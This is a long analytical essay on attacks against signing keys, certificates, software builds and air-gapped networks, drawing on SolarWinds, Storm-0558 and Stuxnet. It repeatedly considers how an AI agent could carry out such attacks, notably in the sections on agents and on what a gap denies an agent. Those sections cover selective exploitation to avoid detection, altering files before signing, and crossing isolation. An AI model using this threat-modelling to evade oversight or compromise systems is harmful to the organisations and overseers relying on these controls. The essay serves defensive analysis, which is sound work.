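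Flame's forgery depended on the attackers' skill at mathematics. They used a previously unknown type of collision attack, and Marc Stevens, who analysed it at CWI, said the design took "world-class cryptanalysis". In 2012 such skill was a reasonable sign that a government was involved. It would be a weaker sign today because AI systems can now do original mathematics at a very high level.

Certificates now mostly rely on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures and SHA-2 hash functions. To forge a certificate as Flame's makers did, an AI system would need a practical way to find collisions in those hash functions. To forge signatures more generally, it would need to factor very large numbers or solve the corresponding problem for elliptic curves. As of early December 2026, no published AI result appears to do any of these things. Some recent results concern how an algorithm's running time grows with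 input size, and such a result can be important without making any real key easier to break.

The DNS root key that came into service in October 2026 is a 2048-bit RSA key. IANA assumed in its 2025 policy that such keys need to resist attack for about five years. That assumption looks reasonable on current evidence, but it is a forecast about mathematics made before much of the recent progress.

Defenders had more than four years between the first MD5 collision and the ban, but an important Microsoft service still missed the deadline. If AI shortens the time between a theoretical weakness and a usable attack, organisations will need to find and replace old algorithms faster than Microsoft did.

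### Public logs, removal and shorter lifetimes

The web's main response to DigiNotar was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose operators can add entries but cannot remove them without being detected. A CA submits each certificate to several logs and receives signed receipts. Chrome has required these receipts for new certificates since 2018, and other major browsers now do the same. These browsers therefore reject an attacker's new certificate for Google unless it has been submitted to the public logs.

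Public logs can expose a false certificate if someone checks them, but they don't prevent a CA from issuing it. Starting in February 2024, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public DNS service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring failed to alert anyone, and they came to light in September 2025. Fina said it had been testing its own systems, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse.

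In April 2025 a researcher showed that a flaw in one of SSL.com's automated checks could lead the CA to conclude wrongly that an applicant controlled a domain. SSL.com disabled the check and revoked 11 certificates. As with Comodo, the identity check had failed, but this time the fault was in software.

Private CAs on classified networks usually don't record their certificates in public logs, because doing so would reveal the names of internal machines. They need their own log, stored where an intruder on the CA server cannot alter it.

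Browser makers can also remove a CA from their lists of trusted CAs. Google acted against Entrust in 2024, and against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock in 2025, without waiting for a breach. It cited repeated failures to follow the rules and set dates after which Chrome would reject new certificates from each. Removal is one of the few decisions in the public system that people still make, and it takes months. It would be much harder for a classified network with a single CA of its own, as it was for the Dutch government.

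The newest measure is a schedule for shortening the lifespan of public website certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted it in April 2025.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
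| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the time a stolen key or false certificate remains useful, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was valid for two years. Under a 47-day limit, it would have expired around 26 August 2011, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it.

The effect of shorter certificate lifetimes on staffing is more certain. An organisation with 1,000 certificates would renew two or three a day if each lasted 398 days, and at least 21 a day if each lasted 47. Hardly any organisations will do that by hand, so software will largely replace people in routine issuance on the public web. That software will need standing permission to request certificates and install new keys, and an agent that takes it over will gain the same permission.

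The schedule does not apply to private CAs. A government network can keep longer lifetimes and in-person checks for its most sensitive credentials if it pays for the staff.

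## Signing keys, software updates and the SolarWinds compromise

An intruder made DigiNotar, a certificate authority, sign false certificates. The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, a Texas maker of network management software, tampered with its product before the company signed it, so they did not need a false certificate or a stolen signing key. Up to 18,000 customers then downloaded the altered software, which carried a genuine signature.

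### How publishers sign software

Code signing applies digital signatures to programs. The publisher holds a private key and a certificate that permits it to sign software. A typical release goes through five steps.

1. Programmers write source code and store it in a shared repository.
2. A build server compiles the source into files that a computer can run.
3. The signing system computes a digest of each finished file and signs it with the publisher's private key.
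4. The publisher puts the signed files on its download server.
5. The customer's computer verifies the signature and the certificate before it installs the update. Some systems check again each time they load the program.

Verification fails if anyone changes a file after step 3. But if someone tampers with the code during step 1 or 2, the publisher signs the tampered version. The customer cannot detect the tampering because they receive only the finished files.

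A valid signature therefore does not show that anyone at the publisher knew what was in the file. Customers often treat it as if it did, partly because their approval of a product usually extends to its updates.

Attackers can also steal a publisher's key and sign their own files, as the makers of the Stuxnet worm apparently did for two of its drivers.

### How login tokens work

Signatures also control who can log in. In many organisations staff sign in once, to an identity provider, and then use email, file storage and other services without typing a password again. The identity provider checks the password and any second factor, such as a code on a phone. It then issues a token, a short statement with a signature attached:

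statement = (user, service, expiry time)

token = statement + Sign(provider's private key, statement)

The email service verifies the token's signature with the provider's public key. It lets the user in if the signature is valid, the token has not expired and the token names the right service. The service does not receive the password, and it usually doesn't check with the provider that the provider issued the token.

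Anyone with the private signing key can create a valid token for any user the key covers. Strong passwords and second factors do not prevent this, because they protect the login step, which the forger skips.

A token may last only an hour or so, so the provider has to sign new ones all day. The token-signing key therefore has to be available to a running computer, unlike a root key, which can be kept in a safe between key ceremonies.

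### Inside the SolarWinds build

SolarWinds' Orion software monitors an organisation's servers and network equipment, so it tends to have wide access. SolarWinds' account of the attack, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, says the attackers had access to the company's development environment and internal systems for at least nine months before October 2019. They did a test run that month. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021) that they put harmless code into a build to see whether it would reach the released product.

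SolarWinds Orion releases between March and June 2020 contained a backdoor that investigators named Sunburst. The attackers had planted a tool in the automated build environment that inserted the backdoor during compilation. They did not change the source code repository, so a programmer reviewing the source would not have found the backdoor.

The signing system worked as designed. The update came from SolarWinds' own servers with a valid certificate in the company's name, and SANS Institute's *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* says the certificate was not believed to have been compromised.

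SolarWinds does not know exactly how the attackers first got in. It lists three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or deceiving an employee. According to SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector*, the United States and other governments have officially linked the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

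### 18,000 downloads, about 100 victims

Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded an affected version, a figure often mistaken for the number of organisations the attackers broke into. The attackers broke into only a few of them. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger, the official leading the response, put the compromises at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. A joint statement from the FBI, the NSA and two other agencies, quoted by Fortune (2021), also referred to "a much smaller number" than had received the update.

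SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through Sunburst. The company had a reason to prefer a low number, but its estimate is close to the government's. The two figures may cover different groups of victims, since Senator Mark Warner told the hearing that some victims of the wider campaign did not use SolarWinds' software. By either figure, the attackers hacked less than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the update.

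SolarWinds says that two groups of customers could not have been affected: those who downloaded the update but never installed it, and those who installed it on a server without internet access. In the second group, the backdoor passed the signature check but was useless because it could not contact the attackers' server.

The nine agencies were the departments of State, Justice, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. That list comes from The Week's *NASA, FAA reportedly among 9 federal agencies targeted in alleged Russian cyberattack*, which summarises *Washington Post* reporting. NASA and the FAA neither confirmed nor denied their inclusion.

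There is no public evidence that the attackers reached a classified network. Fortune (2020) reported that the Pentagon said in December 2020 it had found no intrusions from the campaign in any of its networks, classified or unclassified. The Justice Department, quoted in ABA Journal's *Federal court documents and DOJ emails compromised in cybersecurity breach*, said the attackers had potentially accessed about 3% of its emails but that it had no indication of any effect on classified systems. Dave Frederick, executive director of US Cyber Command, told an industry event covered by The Record that there was no evidence of a compromise in Defense Department networks, but that this did not rule out exposure.

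These statements are reassuring but not conclusive. They date from the months around the discovery, officials might not announce a breach of a classified network, and Neuberger admitted that the government had poor visibility even into its own networks. The joint statement published by CISA (2021), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, says the NSA was advising owners of national security systems, which suggests that officials took possible exposure seriously. If the classified networks were not compromised, it isn't clear whether they had no affected Orion servers, or had them but were protected by having no route to the internet.

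In response to the SolarWinds compromise, the U.S. Courts began accepting highly sensitive documents only on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive, and storing them on stand-alone computers.

### From the update to the login keys

Sunburst only gave the attackers initial access. Mandia told the Senate hearing that once inside a victim's network, they first went after its keys and tokens so that they could log in the same way its employees did.

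Many organisations run their own sign-in server and configure their cloud provider to accept the tokens it signs. An intruder who gains control of the server's signing key can log in to the organisation's cloud email as any employee, without a password or second factor. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds hired to investigate, testified that the attackers used this method to move from victims' own networks into the cloud. He said it had been publicly documented since 2017.

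An attacker using a token made with a stolen signing key looks to a defender like an employee logging in. This access is also hard to revoke, because removing the tampered software does not cancel the key or the tokens made with it. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy triggered a feature in the Sunburst malware that stopped it from running, but that did not evict attackers who already had another way in.

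Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued at the hearing that organisations should move more of their systems to the cloud, because all the attacks had begun on customers' own servers, where Microsoft could not see them. Moving to the cloud does give the provider more visibility, but it also concentrates trust in the provider's signing keys. Two years later, attackers were found to have one of Microsoft's signing keys.

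### The second phone

FireEye was itself a victim, and its staff found the backdoor because an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, dates this first sign to late November 2020. The login system had accepted the phone, and such registrations are common when a popular new model comes out. According to ASIS International, a security industry association, FireEye's security team asked the employee whether he had registered the phone, and he said no.

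About 100 FireEye employees then worked on the investigation. After exhausting their other leads, they reverse-engineered the Orion software because an Orion server was their earliest sign of compromise. The update contained 18,000 files, and the analysis produced more than a million lines of low-level code. On 12 December FireEye told SolarWinds that it had found an implant. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the discovery public the next day.

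By then the intruder had passed every relevant automated check. Customers' computers had accepted the update's signature, and FireEye's login system had accepted the intruder's credentials and new phone. Asking the employee whether he had a new phone worked because the intruder could not change that fact from inside the network. Emailing the question to his work account would have been much less reliable, since the intruder might have been able to answer it.

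Even so, FireEye could easily have missed the intruder. Detection depended on an automated alert and on someone following up an event that seemed likely to be innocent, and it came about eight months after the first tampered release. The check exposed the intruder but didn't prevent anything. If FireEye had required the same conversation before accepting any new phone, it would have blocked that registration, but it would also have needed a call every time an employee bought a new phone.

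The attackers' restraint probably helped them stay hidden for so long. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each organisation they actively exploited had a 1% chance of noticing. With 100 such organisations, the chance that at least one would notice is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

With 1,000 it would be over 99.99%. The attackers gave up some intelligence by leaving most of the 18,000 customers alone, but they greatly reduced the risk of losing everything. An AI agent that exploited every opening it found would be easier to catch than one this selective.

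### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and about 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The attackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes the group as affiliated with China and calls the intrusion preventable.

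The attackers had a token-signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Two further failures made it much more powerful than it should have been.

The first was its age. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys for its consumer services by hand, but stopped altogether after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic warning about old keys that were still valid.

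The second was its reach. The key was for consumer accounts and should not have given access to business or government accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise verification keys together, and had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for businesses, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The combination gave the attackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Signature verification worked correctly throughout, but validation failed to check that the key was authorized to sign for these accounts.

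The State Department was the first to notice the breach. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. It went off on 16 June 2023, a day after they first saw anomalies. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had been wrong before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. They could do this only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. The Commerce Department did not have the licence, learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later, and could not review what the attackers had done.

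Like FireEye, the State Department was a customer that followed up on a doubtful alert. The log it checked came from Microsoft's own service, so the check was not strictly out-of-band, but it didn't depend on the stolen key. CISA's tests indicated that the attackers could not have read the mail without generating entries in that log, however good their tokens were.

Nobody had yet established how Storm-0558 got the key when the Board finished its review in March 2024. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. In September 2023 it announced a probable explanation: a computer in the signing system had crashed in 2021, the file recording its memory had included the key, and staff had moved that file to a less protected network where the attackers controlled an engineer's account. Microsoft then realised that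 it had never found a file containing the key. It told the Board in November but did not correct its public statement until the following March.

Microsoft still thought the most likely explanation was that operational errors had let the key leave its secure environment, and it considered an insider unlikely. But it lacked the logs to establish when or how the key left, so it could not be sure that it had fixed the problem. The Board says it is also unresolved whether the attackers took other keys.

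### Would the remedies have stopped SolarWinds?

SolarWinds and Storm-0558 are often discussed together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

| Remedy | Tampered Orion update | Storm-0558's forged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent builds, compared before release | Probably would have caught it | No effect |
| Signed record of how each file was built | Probably not on its own | No effect |
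| Signing key kept in hardware | No | Possibly, depending on how the attackers got the key |
| Database of tokens actually issued | No effect | Probably would have blocked them |

**Reproducible builds.** A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce exactly the same file. Many builds are not, often for trivial reasons such as a compiler recording the time of day. Once a publisher has removed these differences, two teams can build the program on separate machines and compare digests:

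digest(build on machine A) = digest(build on machine B)

If an intruder has tampered with machine A alone, the digests will differ. Comparing them would very probably have exposed Sunburst, since the source code was clean and the malicious code appeared only during the build. SolarWinds has since adopted a version of this check, building its software in three environments with separate credentials and comparing the results. The separate credentials are essential, because an intruder with one account that worked in all three environments could alter every build in the same way.

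Orion's customers could not have made this comparison themselves without the source code, so they would have had to rely on SolarWinds or an independent examiner. The comparison would also have missed the attack if the attackers had altered the source instead, because all the builds would have matched. Programmers could at least have seen the malicious code in the source, but reviewers cannot be relied on to spot such code, as the backdoor that a trusted maintainer added to the XZ Utils software showed in 2024.

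A build provenance record is a signed statement of which source code went into a file, which system built it and how. It would expose a malicious version of Orion that was built on another machine and passed off as official. Sunburst, however, came out of the official build system, which was working from the official source, so a record generated by that system would probably have looked normal.

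Stricter forms of provenance do better because they also impose conditions on the build system. SLSA, a framework Google proposed in 2021, requires at its highest current build level that builds cannot influence one another and that a build's own steps cannot access the key that signs the record. Running each build on a fresh machine would have made it harder for the attackers to leave a tool in place for months. This isolation would have provided most of the protection, while the record would mainly have helped investigators afterwards.

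Keeping the signing key in a hardware security module would not have stopped the tampered Orion update, because the attackers did not need to steal the key. SolarWinds' system would have sent the tampered file to the module, which would have signed it. Hardware might have helped more in the second stage, by preventing the attackers from copying the keys of victims' sign-in servers. They could still have had tokens signed through a server they controlled, as DigiNotar's intruder did with certificates, but only until defenders shut them out.

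Whether a hardware security module would have stopped the Storm-0558 key theft depends on how the attackers got the key, which remains unexplained. If the key did leak in a memory file, a module that never released it to the server's memory would have prevented the leak. The Board recommends storing keys in hardware where feasible, but accepts that conventional modules may not handle the volume of signing at the largest providers.

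The Board also recommends that providers record each token they issue and check that record when someone presents one. A forger with the right key can produce a valid signature, but the forged token will not be in the provider's records unless the forger can also write to the database. DigiNotar's staff found some of its false certificates in much the same way. The Board says Google already relies on such records as far as possible. Outside services that accept a provider's tokens without access to its database cannot use this method.

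The simplest measure a customer could have taken alone against Sunburst was to keep the Orion server off the internet. Delaying updates would also have helped, but only if the delay lasted months, and other flaws would have gone unfixed in the meantime.

### What this means for an agent

No known step in either attack required anyone to enter a building. The attackers worked through networked computers that could either sign things or supply the material for signing. A capable AI agent could in principle do the same. But nobody has established how the SolarWinds attackers first got in or how Microsoft's key got out, and either event might have involved a person.

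SolarWinds is an imperfect example of acting alone because, under a strict definition, the deceived administrators who installed the update count as helpers. But the attackers did not have to contact or persuade them, since administrators are supposed to install signed updates promptly. Where updates install automatically, no administrator has to take that step.

The need for so much skilled labour used to offer some protection against such attacks. Smith told the Senate hearing that Microsoft's analysts believed at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds campaign. The estimate may be high, and Microsoft had some reason to stress the size of its opponent because it was one of the victims. Even if the true number was 100, few organisations other than governments could have assembled such a team in 2019. Someone who can run thousands of copies of an AI agent would have less difficulty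 supplying the labour.

A publisher signs releases only every few weeks or months, so it can keep its code-signing key offline in a guarded room, which makes theft much harder. An agent on the network could not use the key directly, but it could still alter a file before honest staff sign it, as SolarWinds' attackers did. The staff could catch the change only if they first compared the file with a copy built somewhere the agent cannot reach. A login provider cannot keep its signing key offline, because it must issue tokens at all hours.

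## Air gaps and the Stuxnet case

An air gap gives a whole network the protection that spared the SolarWinds customers whose Orion servers had no internet access. A person has to carry anything that enters or leaves. People do this every working day, and the makers of Stuxnet relied on them to get the worm into an Iranian nuclear plant.

### What counts as an air gap

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that "are not connected physically" and between which data moves "only manually, under human control". Its example is a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another.

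This wording leaves it unclear whether a wireless link breaks the gap. CA/Browser Forum members discussed the problem in 2022. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) quotes a proposal from another member, Ben Wilson, to rule out all networking, including electrical and wireless, and require both a person and a transfer device to move data.

US government usage adds a requirement for review. NIST's glossary entry for *logical perimeter*, which comes from the committee that sets rules for national security systems, gives "air gap" as the common name for the place where an appropriate authority reliably reviews a system's output. A gap where a technician carries a drive between networks without checking its contents meets Shirey's definition but not this one. The difference matters because most of the known attacks seem to have succeeded at gaps where people carried data that nobody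 effectively reviewed.

Vendors use "air gap" more loosely. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes systems that share a rack with the machines they are separated from, as well as "logical air gaps", which are really logical separation. IBM's *What is an air gap?* also lists logical and cloud air gaps, and says they are easier to keep up to date than physical ones but less secure.

| Arrangement | Is there a connection? | What determines whether data crosses |
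|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No | Whether a person carries it |
| One-way link, such as a data diode | Yes, in one direction | Hardware fixes the direction, and software usually sends the data |
| Logical separation | Yes | Software and its settings |
| Network with no direct internet link | Yes, through other internal networks or remote access | The security of every machine along the way |

Organisations often describe the last arrangement as "isolated". DigiNotar's certificate servers were isolated only in this sense.

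### Why people keep crossing the gap

An isolated network still needs software updates and new configuration files, and its users need to get reports out. Equipment breaks, and the people who can repair it usually work for another company.

Industrial plants depend especially heavily on visitors. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a study of Stuxnet, that many industrial controllers have no screen, keyboard or network connection, so engineers must plug in a laptop to configure them. If the engineer is a contractor, they probably use the same laptop at other clients' sites.

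A site that admits 20 laptops and drives a week admits about 1,000 a year. If one in 1,000 is infected, the site should expect about one infected device a year. Scanning devices on entry would catch common malware, but Langner points out that antivirus software relies on a list of known threats, which wouldn't include a program written for one target.

Sites can reduce the number of crossings only by delaying security fixes further. In Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems*, Alexis Dorais-Joncas of the Slovak security company ESET notes that much of the malware built for isolated networks exploited flaws that were already publicly known. He told ESET's news service that air gaps give extra protection but are "not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and poor employee habits.

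### How Stuxnet got in

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, wanted to damage the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by taking over the industrial controllers that ran them. Langner cautions that nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected, so its effect is uncertain.

In their 2011 dossier on Stuxnet, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec thought the kind of industrial controllers it targeted were unlikely to be connected to the internet. The Windows computers that engineers used to program them were often not even on the internal network.

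Stuxnet had at least two main versions, which crossed the air gap differently. Langner says someone had to either install the early version, which existed by 2007, directly on a computer, most likely an engineer's laptop, or carry it on a USB stick inside an infected configuration file. The file infected a computer only when someone opened it with the controller maker's engineering software.

The later version, from 2009 and 2010, spread by itself over trusted networks and on USB sticks. Langner infers that the attackers could no longer infect authorised staff's computers directly, or that the equipment they now wanted to attack was looked after by other firms, which they could not reach.

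This later version also came to carry genuine digital signatures, because its makers had obtained the signing credentials of two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Symantec speculates that someone may have physically entered both companies' premises, which were close together. Verisign, the certificate authority, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July 2010 and JMicron's six days later. Revocation does little to protect a computer behind an air gap, which cannot receive the revocation notice until somebody carries it in.

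The signatures made Windows less likely to reject Stuxnet's files, but the samples from June 2009 had no signed drivers and still infected computers at four organisations with a presence in Iran.

Those organisations are the best evidence of how the later version spread. Stuxnet recorded each computer it infected, and Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations. The first infection at each came between 12 hours and 28 days after the attackers compiled that copy of the worm. That is quick, but it is the time taken to reach an organisation outside the plant's most protected area, probably a contractor, rather than a centrifuge.

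According to Langner, the attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security than the plant, and waited for them to carry their laptops and USB sticks inside and connect them to critical systems, "unchallenged by any guards". He argues that security specialists had spent years worrying about malicious insiders and had overlooked people who help an attacker without knowing it.

The contractors who brought the worm in also carried it out. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Langner says contractors took infected laptops to other clients, some of which may have had air gaps of their own, and the worm then reached other continents through remote-access links between trusted networks. He rejects the popular explanation that a programming error caused the spread.

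### The Dutch engineer

Who brought in the early version is disputed. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer working in Dubai. *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024) summarises the newspaper's report that Dutch intelligence recruited him in 2005 and that he installed equipment containing the malware at Natanz in 2007. One of the newspaper's sources said the equipment was a water pump.

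The account of Stuxnet's delivery by water pump is uncertain. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* quotes Langner's objection that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, could not confirm the story because the information is still classified. Earlier reports had described a USB stick. Reports also differ on who the carrier was. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* notes that two journalists who reported on a Dutch-run mole in 2019 believed he was Iranian. In Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, the cybersecurity researcher Wouter Scherpenisse says that an active role for the Dutch service "cannot be stated with certainty".

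*De Volkskrant* itself suggested that van Sabben may not have known what he was installing. Whether he knew or not, a person took the malware into the plant in all of these versions.

### Nobody steering, nobody able to see

Once Stuxnet had crossed the air gap, it had to work without instructions. Symantec's researchers infer that its makers built in every function the sabotage required because the key computer probably had no route to the internet. Copies on connected machines could still report to the attackers' servers and fetch updates until Iran's telecommunications provider blocked that traffic in August 2010. Langner says the attackers then lost all online control, and that they never had a way to switch off the code on infected controllers.

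Stuxnet's developers had to learn about the plant in great detail before they started. According to Langner, a modest change to the plant's configuration could have made the early version useless, and Iran made several such changes over the years.

The operators at Natanz were also poorly placed to notice the attack. When the early version attacked, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the control-room screens and alarm software. Langner stresses that, contrary to most accounts, the later version did not do this, although any screen showing the affected values would have displayed the last normal ones. In both versions, the readings came through controllers that the attackers had taken over, so watching the screens more closely would not have helped.

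The staff had one independent channel during the later attack. Langner thinks they could have heard the centrifuges changing speed if they had taken off their protective headsets in the hall. Like FireEye's question to an employee about his phone, this check was outside the attackers' control. An air gap does not provide such a check by itself, so someone has to install a separate instrument or listen to the machines.

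### Agent.btz and the cases since

In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz got into classified US military networks. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010), a Defense Department news report, describes it as the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, said someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. He admitted, in remarks reported by CHDS, a US homeland security education centre, that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

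Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. But Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reported that some of the troops who worked to contain the worm found little evidence for this. The worm was a variant of a fairly harmless one that was already three years old, and the clean-up took nearly 14 months. If the doubters are right, nobody aimed the worm at the classified network, and it got in because staff were moving files as part of their ordinary work.

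The broadest survey, ESET (2021), reviewed all 17 malware toolkits then publicly known to target air-gapped networks, including Agent.btz and Stuxnet. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap. Attackers operated most of them remotely by infecting an internet-connected computer and relying on someone to carry a drive between it and the isolated network. The rest involved no internet-connected computer, and ESET concludes that they needed an operator or collaborator on site. About half of the 17 could only bring data out, so the attackers could not send new commands to the malware inside.

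None of these programs acted alone, since a person carried every drive. In the remotely operated cases, however, the attackers generally did not have to persuade anyone to do so, because staff were already taking drives back and forth. The carrier may never receive a message from the attacker, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuasion offers little reassurance here. Sometimes the attackers also had to trick a user into opening a file on the isolated machine, but in other cases the malware ran without anyone opening anything.

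Cases since the review follow much the same pattern. In early 2023 the security company Kaspersky discovered attacks on a type of secure USB drive that an Asian government used to move data between sensitive systems. Risky Business' *Mysterious APT compromises secure USBs* considers the attackers very likely to be Chinese, although Kaspersky did not name a state. A rule that staff must use only approved drives would not have prevented this, because the attackers had compromised the approved drives.

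GoldenJackal, an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats, has attacked air-gapped systems with at least two sets of tools. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* (2024) reports that the group attacked a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. The article also reports that ESET's researchers identified a 2019 attack on the isolated systems of a South Asian embassy in Belarus.

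The most recent case is a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to APT37, a North Korean group. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, shows that the group's tools can pass commands and stolen data between connected and isolated computers on removable media. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* lists six tools, five of them previously undocumented. Park does not identify any air-gapped network that the group breached, so the evidence shows only what the tools can do.

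### What the record leaves out

These counts cover only attacks that somebody discovered and made public, and an air gap makes discovery harder. ESET learns of new malware partly from reports that its products send back, and a computer on an isolated network sends none. Several of the 17 toolkits were in use for years before anyone exposed them. Three are known only from leaked documents, and ESET has never found a sample in use. Someone submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but nobody recognised it as malware for about six years.

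The true number of attacks is therefore probably higher. The mix of recorded attacks may also be skewed, since companies that look for malware are more likely to find an infected drive than a bribed technician or a tampered component. Nobody publishes how many attackers failed or gave up because of an air gap, so the success rate cannot be calculated from the record.

Researchers have shown that an isolated computer can also leak data through its physical emissions. This requires a receiver close enough to pick up the signal and malware already on the computer. *Mind The Gap* (2024) treats leakage as a stage that follows the initial breach. ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that had used such a method. An agent outside the network could not get in this way, and high-security sites usually restrict what equipment people can bring near their machines.

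### Did Stuxnet discredit the air gap?

Langner thinks that people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps missed one of its most basic lessons. The attackers had shown how to get past a gap by infecting the mobile computers of contractors who were allowed inside. He agrees that separating networks is good but thinks it is not enough, because filtering network traffic does not stop someone who walks up to the equipment with a laptop.

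Defenders of air gaps can reply that the gap made the operation slow and expensive, and kept it out of reach of nearly everyone. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) says that breaching an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one, and that only advanced, persistent groups have built toolkits for it. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) estimates that a core team of five to ten people worked on Stuxnet for six months, not counting testers, managers and others. *De Volkskrant* reported a cost of $1 billion to $2 billion, attributed second-hand to Hayden, but two experienced malware researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted that figure.

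But much of this expense had little to do with the air gap. Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went on disguising the sabotage as unreliable equipment. The attackers also had to test Stuxnet on a working replica of part of the plant, which they would have needed even if Natanz had been connected to the internet. Langner believes that attackers who cared less about secrecy and chose more ordinary targets would not need a state's resources.

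ESET's finding about advanced groups also depends partly on its definition, which covers only malware with a hidden way of communicating across the gap. This excludes an ordinary worm that somebody carries in by accident, though such a worm may do plenty of damage.

Langner has the stronger argument about whether malware can get in. If the doubts about Agent.btz are justified, an old and unremarkable worm entered classified networks with almost no effort by anyone. The reply is much stronger about what happens after entry. Stuxnet's makers could not correct or recall it inside the plant, and half of the toolkits in ESET's review had no way to receive commands. The air gap seems to have let malware in but restricted outside control of it quite well, which is more relevant to an AI agent than to a worm.

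### What a gap denies an AI agent

An agent working over a network normally relies on remote direction from a person or another system, a way to send out what it finds, and a connection to its AI model, which often runs in a data centre elsewhere. How much of this an air gap cuts off depends on which side of the gap the agent starts on.

| Agent's position | Remote direction | A way to send results out | A model running elsewhere |
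|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the network | Cut off once its code is inside, except through carried media | Only on media that someone carries back | Out of reach of code inside the gap |
| Deployed inside | Not needed, because staff inside give it work | Seldom needed, because staff read the results on site | Not needed if the model runs inside |
| Confined inside | Available only from operators on site | Only through people and media that leave | Out of reach |

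An air gap constrains an AI agent most when the agent's model runs outside it. An agent's main advantage over a worm is that it can look at the result of one step before choosing the next. If the model stays outside, the code that crosses the gap is an ordinary program that has to cope with whatever it finds. The agent could wait for a drive to come back, but if it got one reply a week, a task that needs 100 rounds of trial and error would take almost two years, and the plant might change its equipment in that time. The same task might take an afternoon on a connected network.

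Carrying in the model as well would be difficult because the most capable models need specialised processors that few offices or factories have. Smaller models already run on ordinary computers, so this part of the air gap's protection may weaken as those models improve.

An agent with enough knowledge of the target could still operate without feedback, as Stuxnet did. AI might considerably reduce the programming work. It would help less with learning what is inside a secret plant or building a physical replica of it, which were among the hardest parts of the Stuxnet operation.

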